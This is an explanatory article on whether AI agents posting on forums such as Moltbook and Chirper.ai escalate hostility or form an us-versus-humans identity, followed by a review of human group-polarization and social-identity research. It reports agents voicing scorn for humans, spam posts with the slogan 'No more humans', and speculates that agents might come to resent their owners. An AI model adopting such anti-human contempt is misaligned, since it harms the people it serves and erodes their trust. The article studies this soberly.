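# Escalation, group polarization and us-versus-humans identity in threads written by AI agents

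## What it would mean for an agent thread to escalate

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can keep reading new material, taking notes and acting instead of stopping after one answer, as a plain chatbot does. On a few websites, agents post public messages and reply to one another, as people do on a forum. They sometimes complain about humans or express scorn for them. This has raised the questions of whether agents who build on one another's posts turn mild grievances into contempt, and whether a shared identity as agents makes them hostile to humans. Here, a grievance is a complaint about something a person or group did, while contempt is the judgment that a person or group is inferior or worthless, whatever they did.

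Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from two platforms. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta has owned it since March 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments there, from about 185,000 active agents. Chirper.ai, which is more like X, launched in April 2023, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). A person writes a short description of a character, and the platform runs the account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents over roughly a year.

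### How an agent comes to write a reply

A language model takes in text and continues it. To get a forum reply, a program must first assemble a text containing the agent's character, its notes, whatever part of the thread it has fetched, and an instruction to respond. Moltbook agents typically use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and keeps most of this material in plain text files.

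An agent's persona, the standing instructions that give it a character and interests, is stored in a file named SOUL.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. Owners can write their own or keep the default, which includes the line "Have opinions." Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and varied one part of the setup at a time. With model and schedule held constant, an agent with a "Contrarian" persona used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent. A terse "Oracle" averaged nine words a message, and an "Explainer" averaged 261. The study had only one agent per persona, and its list of disagreement phrases included words as mild as "but", so the results show that a persona shapes how an agent writes, but not that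 it makes the writing hostile.

A timer prompts a Moltbook agent to act. The platform's installation file has the agent add Moltbook to its list of periodic tasks. In the original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 30 January 2026, the agent was to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it if four or more hours had passed since the last check. On 5 February the platform cut the interval to 30 minutes, according to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, who recovered old versions of the instruction files from a web archive (*Form Without Function*, 2026).

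The checklist also determines how much of a thread an agent sees. Wilson and colleagues wrote one with seven steps. The agent checks its notifications and answers comments on its own posts. It fetches the 25 newest posts and comments on three that interest it, solving a disguised arithmetic problem each time to make the comment visible. It then upvotes, follows other agents, writes a post if it has something to add, and records the time. No step involves reading the replies already under a stranger's post. An agent that follows the list therefore answers strangers at depth 1, directly under the opening post (depth 0). It reaches depth 2 only when it answers a comment on its own post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's official checklist had no step for checking one's own posts for replies until about 1 March 2026, and most threads there never got past direct replies to the opening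 post. These checklists did little to produce the long chains needed for escalation over many replies.

Accounts differ on whether agents remember earlier sessions. In the OpenClaw templates that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, an agent keeps a dated log for each day and a longer file of things worth remembering. It reads the last two days' logs when a session starts, but does not open the longer file in group settings. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. Each description may be true of some agents, since owners can change the settings. The difference matters because an agent without memory cannot carry hostility from one thread to the next, so any hostility it shows must come from its model, its instructions or the text in front of it.

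On Chirper.ai, the platform gives each agent a memory of its own past posts and actions. It also repeatedly presents a menu of actions, such as posting, searching, replying, liking and following, and the model chooses from it.

### Four claims about one thread

Consider an invented thread. An agent opens with "my human ignored my summary". A second agent replies that its human never reads anything either. A third writes that humans ask for work and then waste it, and a fourth concludes that "humans are obsolete". By depth 3, a grievance about one person has become contempt for all people. (The phrase "my human" is real enough. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced it to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggests that agents share something they helped their human with.)

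One could describe this thread as escalation, contagion, group polarization or outgroup derogation, but these are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Escalation means that later messages are more hostile than the earlier ones they answer, whatever the cause. To test for it, a researcher scores every message and checks whether replies score higher than the messages they answer. The score is usually a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how rude or hateful a text is. Comparing all messages at depth 3 with all messages at depth 1 would be a mistake, because few threads get that deep and those that do may have been angrier from the start. A classifier built to catch insults may also miss hostile statements that contain no rude words, such as "humans are obsolete."

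Contagion means that reading hostile text makes the next writer more hostile than it would otherwise have been. Researchers can observe what the same agent would have written under a politer post only if the thread is a simulation that can run twice. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses paired rollouts, which are two runs of one simulated thread that differ in a single respect. Both runs begin with a real post from Reddit's politics forum, chosen to score no higher than 0.5 for toxicity. One agent receives a toxic prompt in one run and a neutral prompt in the other, while the random seed stays the same. The main experiments comprise 1,400 such pairs, from 200 seeds under each of seven thread layouts. If the other agents write more harshly in the toxic run, the prompt must be the cause. Contagion can occur without escalation. For example, if a post scores 0.8 and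 its reply scores 0.4, the thread has become less hostile, but the post has still spread hostility if the reply would have scored 0.1 under a neutral post.

Unlike the first two, which concern tone, group polarization concerns views. After discussion, members hold a more extreme version of the view the group already leaned towards, a pattern that psychologists have studied in human groups since the 1960s. Testing for it would require private answers from each agent before and after the discussion. On a scale from −5 to 5, a group whose average moves from +1 to +2 has polarized, but two agents who start at +3 and −3 and both move to 0 have not. A comparison group should answer twice with no discussion in between, in case repetition alone shifts the answers. Nobody asked the fourth agent in the invented thread for its view beforehand, so we can't rule out that it already thought humans were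 obsolete.

Outgroup derogation means demeaning or harming a group the speaker counts as "them" (the outgroup), beyond merely preferring the group it counts as "us" (the ingroup). Talk of "us" is not enough to show it. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a prolific Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0: "Every one of us on Moltbook has a SOUL.md." That sentence identifies an ingroup without demeaning anyone. A better test would rerun the invented thread with a different culprit. If "another agent ignored my summary" draws equally harsh replies, the agents object to being ignored, whether or not a human did it. Another version could leave the culprit unnamed, as a baseline. Harsher replies about humans than in this baseline would point to derogation, while milder replies about agents would point only to ingroup favoritism, which means treating one's own group better than others.

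### A model of one reply following another

A small piece of algebra helps to keep escalation and contagion apart. Let x(t) be the hostility of the message at depth t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

where a is how strongly a reply follows its parent and b is what the writer adds regardless of the parent. Start both of the following threads from a mildly irritable post, x = 0.2, and let each reply carry over 60% of its parent's hostility, so that a = 0.6. The writers differ only in b.

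| Depth | Mild writers, b = 0.05 | Harsher writers, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.477 |
| Long run | 0.125 | 0.500 |

If a is between 0 and 1, hostility approaches b/(1 − a). When a = 0.6, each reply closes 40% of the remaining gap. Hostility settles at 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 for the mild writers, which is below where the thread began, and at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the harsher writers.

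The second thread escalates even though each writer passes on only part of the hostility it read. Hostility rises because the writers' own tendencies are more hostile than the opening post. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, hostility jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 at the first reply and stays there, although no agent is influenced by any other. Replies amplify the hostility of their parents only if a exceeds 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 0, the same opening post leads to replies at 0.24, 0.288 and 0.346, and hostility keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale.

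Paired rollouts measure a. When the same writers continue a thread once from 0.2 and once from 0.8, b cancels out of the difference between the two runs. With a = 0.6, that difference is 0.36 after one reply and about 0.05 after five. Such an experiment can therefore establish contagion without showing whether ordinary threads heat up, which also depends on b.

The values of a and b will vary among real agents. If a discussion changed its members' views, b would rise as it went on, and an agent's b might be larger when the subject is humans than when it is other agents. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) fits a related equation to data from Chirper.ai, for how masculine or feminine an agent's language was each week. The equation includes the agent's own previous score, the average score of the accounts it follows, a constant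 for each agent and a constant for each week. The coefficient on the followed accounts' average corresponds to a, and the agent's constant corresponds to b. Peer influence was indistinguishable from zero in the early weeks and clearly positive in weeks 33 to 48. This suggests that a can change over time on a single platform, although the study measured gendered language rather than hostility.

### Rival explanations

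An observer of a live platform sees only the messages and has to guess at a and b. A thread can be hostile, or seem to grow hostile, for several reasons other than agents inflaming one another.

An owner can give an agent a hostile persona, and the agent will play it wherever it posts and may even exaggerate it. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents that imitated real social media users wrote few toxic replies when their prompts contained none of the user's past comments. When the prompts included samples of those comments, the agents wrote more toxic replies, and nearly all the models tended to be more toxic than the person they were imitating. In the reply model, a hostile persona is a large b set by the owner.

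*Humans posting through agents.* The 10a Labs report *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people can get past Moltbook's entry test and post through its programming interface. Li tried to estimate how common human involvement was from the timing of posts, assuming that scheduled agents post at even intervals and humans intervene at irregular ones. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed regular enough to be autonomous and 54.8% irregular enough to suggest human involvement. Irregular timing can show that an account isn't on a steady schedule, but it doesn't reliably identify a human author. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, many of which acted at intervals too short for any person. The scheduled interval also changed from four hours to 30 minutes during Li's two weeks of data, which by itself would make an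 agent that followed the schedule look irregular.

Spam from a few scripts can dominate the averages, so counting messages without counting authors can make a handful of accounts look like a widespread mood. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, and 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Some spam looks hostile to humans, such as the 118 identical posts in Li's data that trade votes under the slogan "No more humans". Ten authors out of 30,528 produced 20.5% of everything that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

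Agents pick what they answer, so hostile agents may choose hostile threads. Suppose that a = 0, that quarrelsome agents always write at 0.6 and mild ones at 0.1, and that each kind replies only to its own. Every reply then matches its parent exactly, and an analyst who ignored how agents choose threads would conclude that a = 1. This kind of sorting occurs on Chirper.ai, where Hashemi and Macy found agents 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones at the moment the tie formed, before either could have influenced the other. Choice can also mimic escalation. The "Contrarian" persona came with a preference for threads with strong consensus, so an agent of that type will reply to calm posts and make those threads more hostile. On Moltbook, 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider this figure low and take it as a sign that commenters bring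 their hostility with them. But only about 3% of all the items they labelled were toxic, so the figure is still far above chance, and contagion, choice or a shared topic could each explain it.

In the same data, 35.6% of items about politics were toxic, against 0.5% of items about technology. A thread that drifts from debugging to government will therefore score as more toxic, whether or not its writers affect one another. Threads that turn to grievances against humans are also more likely to be labeled harmful by definition, because this scheme lists anti-human rhetoric as an example of "manipulative" content, along with flattery and appeals to fear. A difference in hostility between threads can count as evidence about the agents only if the threads cover the same subject.

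## 1961 to 1990: why human groups become more extreme after discussion

In a laboratory, psychologists can ask people for their private views before a discussion, which nobody does on a live forum. In 1961 James Stoner had people advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a moderately good outcome and a risky one with a very good outcome. They recommended considerably more risk after discussing the case in a group than they had beforehand, as Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) recount in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. This "risky shift" was a surprise, because earlier work had suggested that groups pull people towards the middle. For example, when Muzafer Sherif had people judge the movement of a point of light together in 1936, their answers were more moderate than the sometimes extreme ones they gave individually,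 according to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter.

Discussion also made cautious groups more cautious. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of American groups, which started out risk-seeking and moved further towards risk, and Taiwanese groups, which started out risk-averse and moved further towards caution. By 1972, psychologists had recognized both shifts as cases of group polarization. Brauer and colleagues counted more than 200 studies of it by 1995.

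### The French students and the measure

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the idea of group polarization in 1969, in experiments with 140 male French secondary-school students. Each student first rated his agreement with statements about either President de Gaulle or Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. Small groups then discussed the statements until they agreed on a rating for each, and the students then rated them again individually.

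The usual measure of polarization is the mean opinion after discussion minus the mean before, with the sign reversed if the group initially leaned negative. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, call any change in the mean a "choice shift" and reserve "polarization" for a shift in the direction of the initial lean. Researchers have since applied the measure to language models. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), the average shift in groups of four agents was −0.09 on a scale from −3 to +3.

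The table gives the French results and those of a 1970 experiment in which David Myers and George Bishop sorted American students into more and less prejudiced groups and had them discuss race relations. The before-and-after figures come from *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude.

| Groups and topic | Scale | Mean before | Mean after | Shift along initial lean |
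|---|---|---|---|---|
| French students on de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| French students on Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 0.48 |
| More prejudiced students on race | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 1.91 |
| Less prejudiced students on race | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

The result for Americans shows that people can come to think worse of an outgroup by talking about it among themselves, with no member of that group present and no new offense. The change was modest, at 8% of the scale's length, and the students finished about one point below neutral and two points above the bottom. Discussion also made them warmer towards de Gaulle, so the process isn't specific to hostility. The experiment didn't test for outgroup derogation, which would require the students to judge Americans more harshly than French people for the same conduct.

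In the studies that checked, people who answered the same questions twice without a discussion in between did not shift, so repetition alone does not explain the change. Moscovici and Zavalloni found that the shifts persisted when students answered individually again, which suggests that the students were not just showing agreement for the group's benefit.

### What averaging can and cannot do

The obvious guess about discussion is that people compromise. Suppose that each member moves to a weighted average of everyone's starting views:

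y(i) = w(i,1)·x(1) + w(i,2)·x(2) + … + w(i,n)·x(n)

Here x(1) to x(n) are the starting views, y(i) is member i's view afterwards, and w(i,j) is the weight that member i gives to member j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If no starting view is above 3, no weighted average of them can be above 3. Repeating the averaging doesn't change this, since each round averages views that are already within the original range. Averaging therefore cannot explain the cases described in the Macmillan chapter where a group ends up more extreme than any of its members was at the start.

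However, averaging can move the mean when some members have more influence than others. If three members start at 1, 2 and 3 and everyone weights them equally, all three end at 2 and the mean doesn't change. If everyone gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, all three end at 2.3. This would count as polarization under the measure, although the members have only compromised, with unequal influence. In an earlier article, also titled *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, Friedkin argued that such inequalities arise in most discussions and ordinarily shift the mean.

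Unequal influence moves a group towards the extreme only if its more extreme members have more influence. Lamm and colleagues cite evidence that people with more extreme positions are more confident, and that groups see them as more influential, though the groups may have formed that impression afterwards, from noticing who had yielded least. Computer models of opinion also tend to rely on this imbalance. According to *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics*, they usually produce shifts towards extremism by including stubborn agents at the ends of the scale.

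The mean can also move because a dissenter gives in. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2. The last one moves to 0, while the others keep their views. The group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2, so the group has polarized. But its members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2, and nobody has become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the early evidence might be of this kind.

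The same ambiguity would affect a thread written by agents. If one agent has a stubborn, hostile persona and the others move partway towards its view, the average view becomes more hostile through compromise alone. A stricter test is whether any agent ends up more hostile than the most hostile agent was at the start.

### New reasons for the same complaint

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed polarization to the arguments people give each other. Each person knows only some of the possible arguments on an issue. People who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side, but not all the same ones. When they talk, each hears new arguments for what they already thought, and so comes to think it more strongly.

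This can leave everyone with a more extreme view than any of them started with. For example, three colleagues are annoyed with a manager who ignored their report. Ana knows that he never opened the previous two. Ben knows that the manager called this one urgent and then went on holiday. Carla knows that he blamed her for leaving out a figure that was in it. We can score each person's view of the manager as the number of excuses they know for him minus the number of criticisms, not counting the ignored report, which they all know about. Each starts at −1. After they compare notes, each knows three criticisms and scores −3.

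| What people know before talking | Starting views | Views after sharing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, each with a different criticism | −1, −1, −1 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Three people, all with the same criticism | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Two with different criticisms, two with different excuses | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The theory thus predicts polarization when members agree for different reasons, no change when they agree for the same reason, and convergence when the group is evenly divided. The scoring is crude because it gives every reason the same weight and assumes that people mention everything they know. The colleagues now have a stronger grievance, with three more specific complaints about one manager, but they would have to make a further inference to despise managers in general.

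Several experiments support the theory. In Burnstein and Vinokur's 1973 and 1974 studies, people polarized after hearing new arguments even when they didn't know what the other members thought. Myers and Bishop found that 76% of the arguments in their discussions favored the side that was already dominant, and that groups with a larger share of such arguments shifted further.

People also polarize by repeating themselves. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues, and had them meet in pairs for one-minute exchanges. A fixed schedule varied how often each student stated an opinion on an issue, from zero to six times, independently of how often the student heard others state theirs. Stating an opinion more often made it more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members took up each other's arguments. A second experiment confirmed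 this by telling some groups to reuse one another's arguments and others not to. This is the closest human parallel to agents who build on one another's posts, and it suggests that agents' views can become more extreme even if a thread contains nothing new, as long as they keep returning to the subject.

Persuasive arguments would polarize language-model agents only if the agents had different reasons. Copies of one model learned from the same training data, so four copies with the same persona may resemble the second row of the table more than the first. The differences would have to come from their owners, notes and personas. An agent told that its owner deleted its work can add that incident to a thread about ignored summaries, whereas an agent with no history can only invent an incident or generalize. The comparison with people is imperfect, because an argument that a model could have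 produced itself may still affect its next reply once it appears in the text the model reads.

### Keeping ahead of the average

According to the social comparison explanation, a group can become more extreme even if its members hear no arguments. People like to think of themselves as slightly above average in whatever quality their group admires. Someone who considers herself bold may discover during the discussion that the others are just as bold. She then takes a bolder position to stay ahead, and the others do the same.

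If social comparison causes polarization, people should polarize merely from learning where others stand. Robert Baron and Gard Roper in 1976, and Myers in 1978, found that they do, even without discussion. But Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient. They were answering critics who thought that comparison motivated the shift and arguments merely helped it along.

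An evenly divided group gives a sharper test of the two explanations. If people want to excel at what their own side values, the two halves should move further apart. If they respond to arguments, the halves should move together, because each hears reasons it had lacked. Vinokur and Burnstein's *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with such groups, involving 455 undergraduates. The two sides moved much closer together. The usual polarization also occurred, but it was small in comparison. This supports the arguments theory, though it doesn't rule out social comparison in groups that already agree. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg pooled the results of 21 published articles and concluded that both processes contribute, with persuasive arguments tending to have the larger effect.

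For social comparison to affect a language-model agent, the agent would have to respond to others' positions as though its standing among them mattered. It might do so because it has learned to imitate people who care about their standing, or because it has been given a persona that seeks followers or upvotes. Even then, the direction of the shift would depend on what the agents treat as admirable. Comparison would make them more scornful of humans only where scorn earned approval, while agents competing to be considerate would become milder.

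### Moving towards what sets the group apart

Neither of these theories deals much with which group people think they belong to. In the 1980s John Turner and Margaret Wetherell proposed that people conform to a group norm, which they defined as the position that best represents what members have in common and what distinguishes them from others, rather than the group's average. This explanation is part of self-categorization theory, which concerns how people come to see themselves as members of a group rather than as individuals.

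Turner's theory includes a way to calculate the norm. A member's meta-contrast ratio is their average distance from the outgroup's positions divided by their average distance from the other members of the ingroup. The member with the highest ratio is the most typical. The table shows the ratios for four hypothetical people at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −5 (very cautious) to +5 (very risky), whose mean is 1.5. They compare themselves with a cautious outgroup at −2 and −1, with a risky one at 4 and 5, and with both.

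| Member's position | Cautious outgroup | Risky outgroup | Both outgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 2.63 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

When the group compares itself with the cautious outgroup, the person at 2 is its most typical member, and conforming to that position makes the group riskier. Against the risky outgroup, the most typical position is 1, and the same people become more cautious. With an outgroup on each side, 1 and 2 are equally typical, so the group should stay at its mean. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, derived these three predictions from the theory and designed an experiment to test them. The other two theories don't obviously explain why the same people with the same arguments would shift in opposite directions depending on whom they compare themselves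 with.

This form of the calculation selects a position that some member already holds, so conforming to it is a special case of weighted averaging, with all the weight on one person. It can explain why a group's mean moves, but not why a group would become more extreme than its most extreme member.

An earlier experiment suggests that a rival group may influence a group's opinions even when the rival is absent. In 1969 Willem Doise asked students for their opinions about their own school, and also asked some of them to estimate what students at a rival school thought of it. According to Lamm and colleagues, the groups reminded of the rival shifted further, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when students answered individually afterwards.

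This explanation applies to an agent only if the text it reads makes a group membership prominent and indicates whom the group differs from. A forum for AI agents does this to some extent, and a thread about "my human" does it more. But the theory predicts a move towards whatever distinguishes agents from humans on the subject being discussed, which might be patience in a thread about reading long documents. In 1970, psychologists began to study the separate question of whether a shared identity brings hostility, using groups formed on arbitrary grounds.

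### Anonymous discussion by computer

Computer discussion let psychologists study groups whose members could not see each other. Early studies found more insults and more extreme decisions than in face-to-face groups. A common explanation was that anonymity makes people less self-aware and so less restrained. Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee suspected that anonymity instead makes people more responsive to group norms, as long as they think of themselves as group members.

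*Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* (Spears and Postmes, 2013) describes a 1990 experiment in which first-year psychology students discussed attitude topics by computer. The researchers told all of them how psychology students typically answered on those topics. They told some that the study was about psychology students as a group, and others that it was about differences in personality. Half of the students sat in separate rooms and half sat facing one another. Isolated students who thought of themselves as psychology students moved most towards the group norm, while isolated students who thought of themselves as individuals moved away from it.

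Anonymity therefore had opposite effects depending on which identity was prominent. A general loss of restraint cannot explain this, and persuasive arguments don't explain it well either, because the groups that moved towards the norm exchanged fewer messages.

Later work supports the general claim about influence better than the particular claim about polarization. In a 2001 study by Tom Postmes and colleagues, groups of four discussed whether a hospital should put efficiency or patient care first, after the researchers had discreetly primed two members of each group to think about efficiency. The other two took up that priority, mainly when the group was anonymous. But *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* varied identifiability and group identity in two-week e-mail discussions, and the predictions about polarization failed. This failure deserves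 some weight because a two-week e-mail discussion is more like a forum thread than a single laboratory session is.

Agents on a text forum cannot see each other, which resembles the isolated condition in the 1990 experiment, but they do have names and distinctive personas. By the experiment's logic, an agent might resist the mood of a thread when it attends to its persona and follow it when it attends to being an AI agent.

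### When groups do not polarize

Groups polarize only if most members lean the same way before the discussion, and mainly on matters of judgment. If someone can demonstrate the answer to a question, as in mathematics, the group can adopt it.

Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme, even when they discuss a matter of judgment. In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017), groups of three discussed online how much to bet on American football games. Everyone in a group had picked the same team to beat the bookmakers' predicted margin. Persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory both imply that members should raise their bets whichever team they picked, but only the groups that had picked the favorite did.

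Gabbay and colleagues think the reason lies in what people argue about. In their example, three investors want to put $4 million, $5 million and $6 million into a company, and rate its chance of success at 60%, 70% and 75% respectively. The sums are evenly spaced, but the investors discuss the chance of success, and the two more optimistic ones are closer together on that. Those two are therefore more likely to form a majority and settle on, say, $5.5 million, half a million above the initial mean. If the estimates were spaced differently, the majority could form at the cautious end, and the group would become more moderate.

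The form of the discussion also matters. On a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado, liberal groups moved to the left and conservative groups to the right, but *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites more recent work in which like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion had enough structure. In the betting experiment, groups in which everyone could talk to everyone shifted more than groups arranged in a chain, where the highest and lowest bettors could communicate only with the person between them. An agent that reads a whole thread before replying is roughly in the position of someone in a group where everyone can talk to everyone, while an agent that sees only the latest comment on its own post is closer to a bettor at the end of a chain.

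## 1970 to 2011: when a shared identity turns into hostility

In the 1950s and 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they wanted things only one of them could have. Muzafer Sherif tested this at boys' holiday camps. He split boys who had already made friends into opposing groups and set up contests that one side had to lose. Friendships between boys in different groups soon collapsed. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) agreed that such contests cause hostility but doubted that hostility required them, because Tajfel had found discrimination between groups that had nothing to compete for.

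### Groups with nothing but a label

Tajfel described his first experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, a 1970 article for Scientific American. The participants were 64 Bristol schoolboys, aged 14 and 15, who came in groups of eight, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Each boy estimated numbers of dots. The experimenters then assigned him at random to one of two groups, but told him the assignment was based on his estimates.

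Each boy then privately divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. According to Lumen Learning's open textbook, the recipients were sometimes both from his own group, sometimes both from the other group, and sometimes one from each. He could never give anything to himself, and favoring his own group earned him nothing. The groups had no history, and their members did not interact as groups. Psychologists call this the minimal-group task, and in 2026 researchers began giving versions of it to language-model agents.

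For each choice, a boy picked one pair of amounts from a printed row of pairs, called a reward matrix. The table shows two matrices of this kind, cut down to five options each.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A, own group gets | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Matrix A, other group gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Matrix B, own group gets | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
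| Matrix B, other group gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A boy who picks 19 and 1 in matrix A may want as much as possible for his own group, or the largest possible lead over the other group. Matrix B separates these motives, because there his group's largest payment comes with an even larger payment to the other group. Together, the two matrices distinguish four goals.

| Goal | Choice in matrix A (own, other) | Choice in matrix B (own, other) |
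|---|---|---|
| Fairness (equal amounts) | 13, 13 | 13, 13 |
| Maximum joint profit (largest total) | 7, 25 | 19, 25 |
| Maximum ingroup profit (most for own group) | 19, 1 | 19, 25 |
| Maximum difference (largest lead) | 19, 1 | 7, 1 |

Real choices usually fall between these points because people mix their goals, so the experimenters also presented matrices with the two rows swapped. In a swapped matrix B, the last option gives 25 to the boy's own group and 19 to the other, so it has the largest total, the most for his group and the largest lead. If he picks that option but stops short of that end in the original matrix, the gap between his two choices measures how much the lead matters to him. A boy who cares only about fairness picks the middle both times and shows no gap.

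Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys divided real money. Profit for their own group did matter, but the clearest effect came from trying to get ahead of the other group, even when this meant less money for their own. In matrix B, a boy who pursued this to the limit would give a member of his own group 12 fewer points than he could have, so that this member ended up 6 points ahead of the other group's member instead of 6 behind. Fairness also influenced the choices, so the typical result was a compromise that favoured the ingroup.

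Michael Billig and Tajfel repeated the experiment in 1973 and told the boys that the groups were random. The boys still discriminated, so they couldn't have been simply rewarding others who saw dots as they did.

Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt objected that the boys might have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Participants who are given only a group label may conclude that it is supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave. Only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and not all of them had acted on it. Tajfel and Turner also asked why a hint about groups should suggest competition, when participants could equally have inferred that they should be fair, or should cooperate to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't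 rule it out, because if people arrive with a learned expectation that groups compete, the experiments measure that expectation as well as any effect of belonging to a group.

### Social identity theory

Tajfel and Turner proposed that people discriminate to think well of themselves. The argument has three steps. People first sort themselves and others into social categories, such as nationalities, professions or the two groups in the laboratory (categorization). They then come to see some of these categories as part of who they are (identification). Because they judge a category by comparing it with others, they look for comparisons that favor their own group (comparison). Self-categorization theory developed the first two steps, and Turner later used it to explain group polarization.

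This explains why the boys would give up money to put their own group ahead. The experiment let them compare the groups only by money, and 19 for their own group and 25 for the other would have put theirs behind.

The theory also holds that groups will compete only under certain conditions. Members must have taken on the group identity themselves, since a label applied by other people is not enough. The situation must offer something worth comparing, and the other group must seem a relevant rival. Turner tested some of this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another group's. The task supposedly measured verbal intelligence, which arts students had been led to regard as important to them. They favored their own group more than science students did. On some measures, students were also more biased against a similar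 group than against a dissimilar one.

This makes it uncertain whether humans are the relevant rivals for agents. An agent that prides itself on its code might compare itself with other coding agents. Tajfel and Turner also pointed out that low-status groups often don't resent those above them. Members who accepted the ranking as legitimate frequently rated their own group poorly and the dominant group well, and antagonism grew when they began to reject the ranking. Similarly, an agent that regards serving its owner as its proper job may not resent humans, but antagonism could grow if it came to see the arrangement as unjust.

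### Favoring "us" without hating "them"

The preference for maximum difference is not necessarily hostility, because a boy may want his group to come first without wanting the other group to suffer. The matrices that set maximum difference against the other goals could not distinguish these motives, because they involved only rewards, so the worst a boy could do to the other group was give it less.

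In later studies, Amélie Mummendey and colleagues had people divide unpleasant outcomes or costs instead, and the usual bias almost disappeared. Participants were much less willing to give the other group more of something bad than to give their own group more money.

Brewer (1999) used this result in *The Psychology of Prejudice* as part of a broader argument that attachment to one group and hostility to another don't rise and fall together. The sociologist William Graham Sumner had claimed in 1906 that they do. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954, arguing that people become attached to their own groups before they form attitudes to particular outgroups. Brewer's own evidence came from a study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, in which one informant told the researchers that "we have our ways and they have their ways." Nearly all the groups rated themselves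 as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than the others, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it wanted from outgroups was about zero.

In experiments of this kind, a stranger without a group label can serve as a baseline for telling favoritism from derogation. Suppose someone gives 7 coins to a member of their own group and 4 to a member of another. The 3-coin gap could come from either one. If they would also give the stranger 4 coins, they have favored the ingroup, but if they would give the stranger 7, they have treated the outgroup badly.

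*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which people decided whether to give up something of their own to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group, with an average effect of d = 0.32. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual decisions vary. If the decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen decision about an ingroup member would be more cooperative than one about an outgroup member 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

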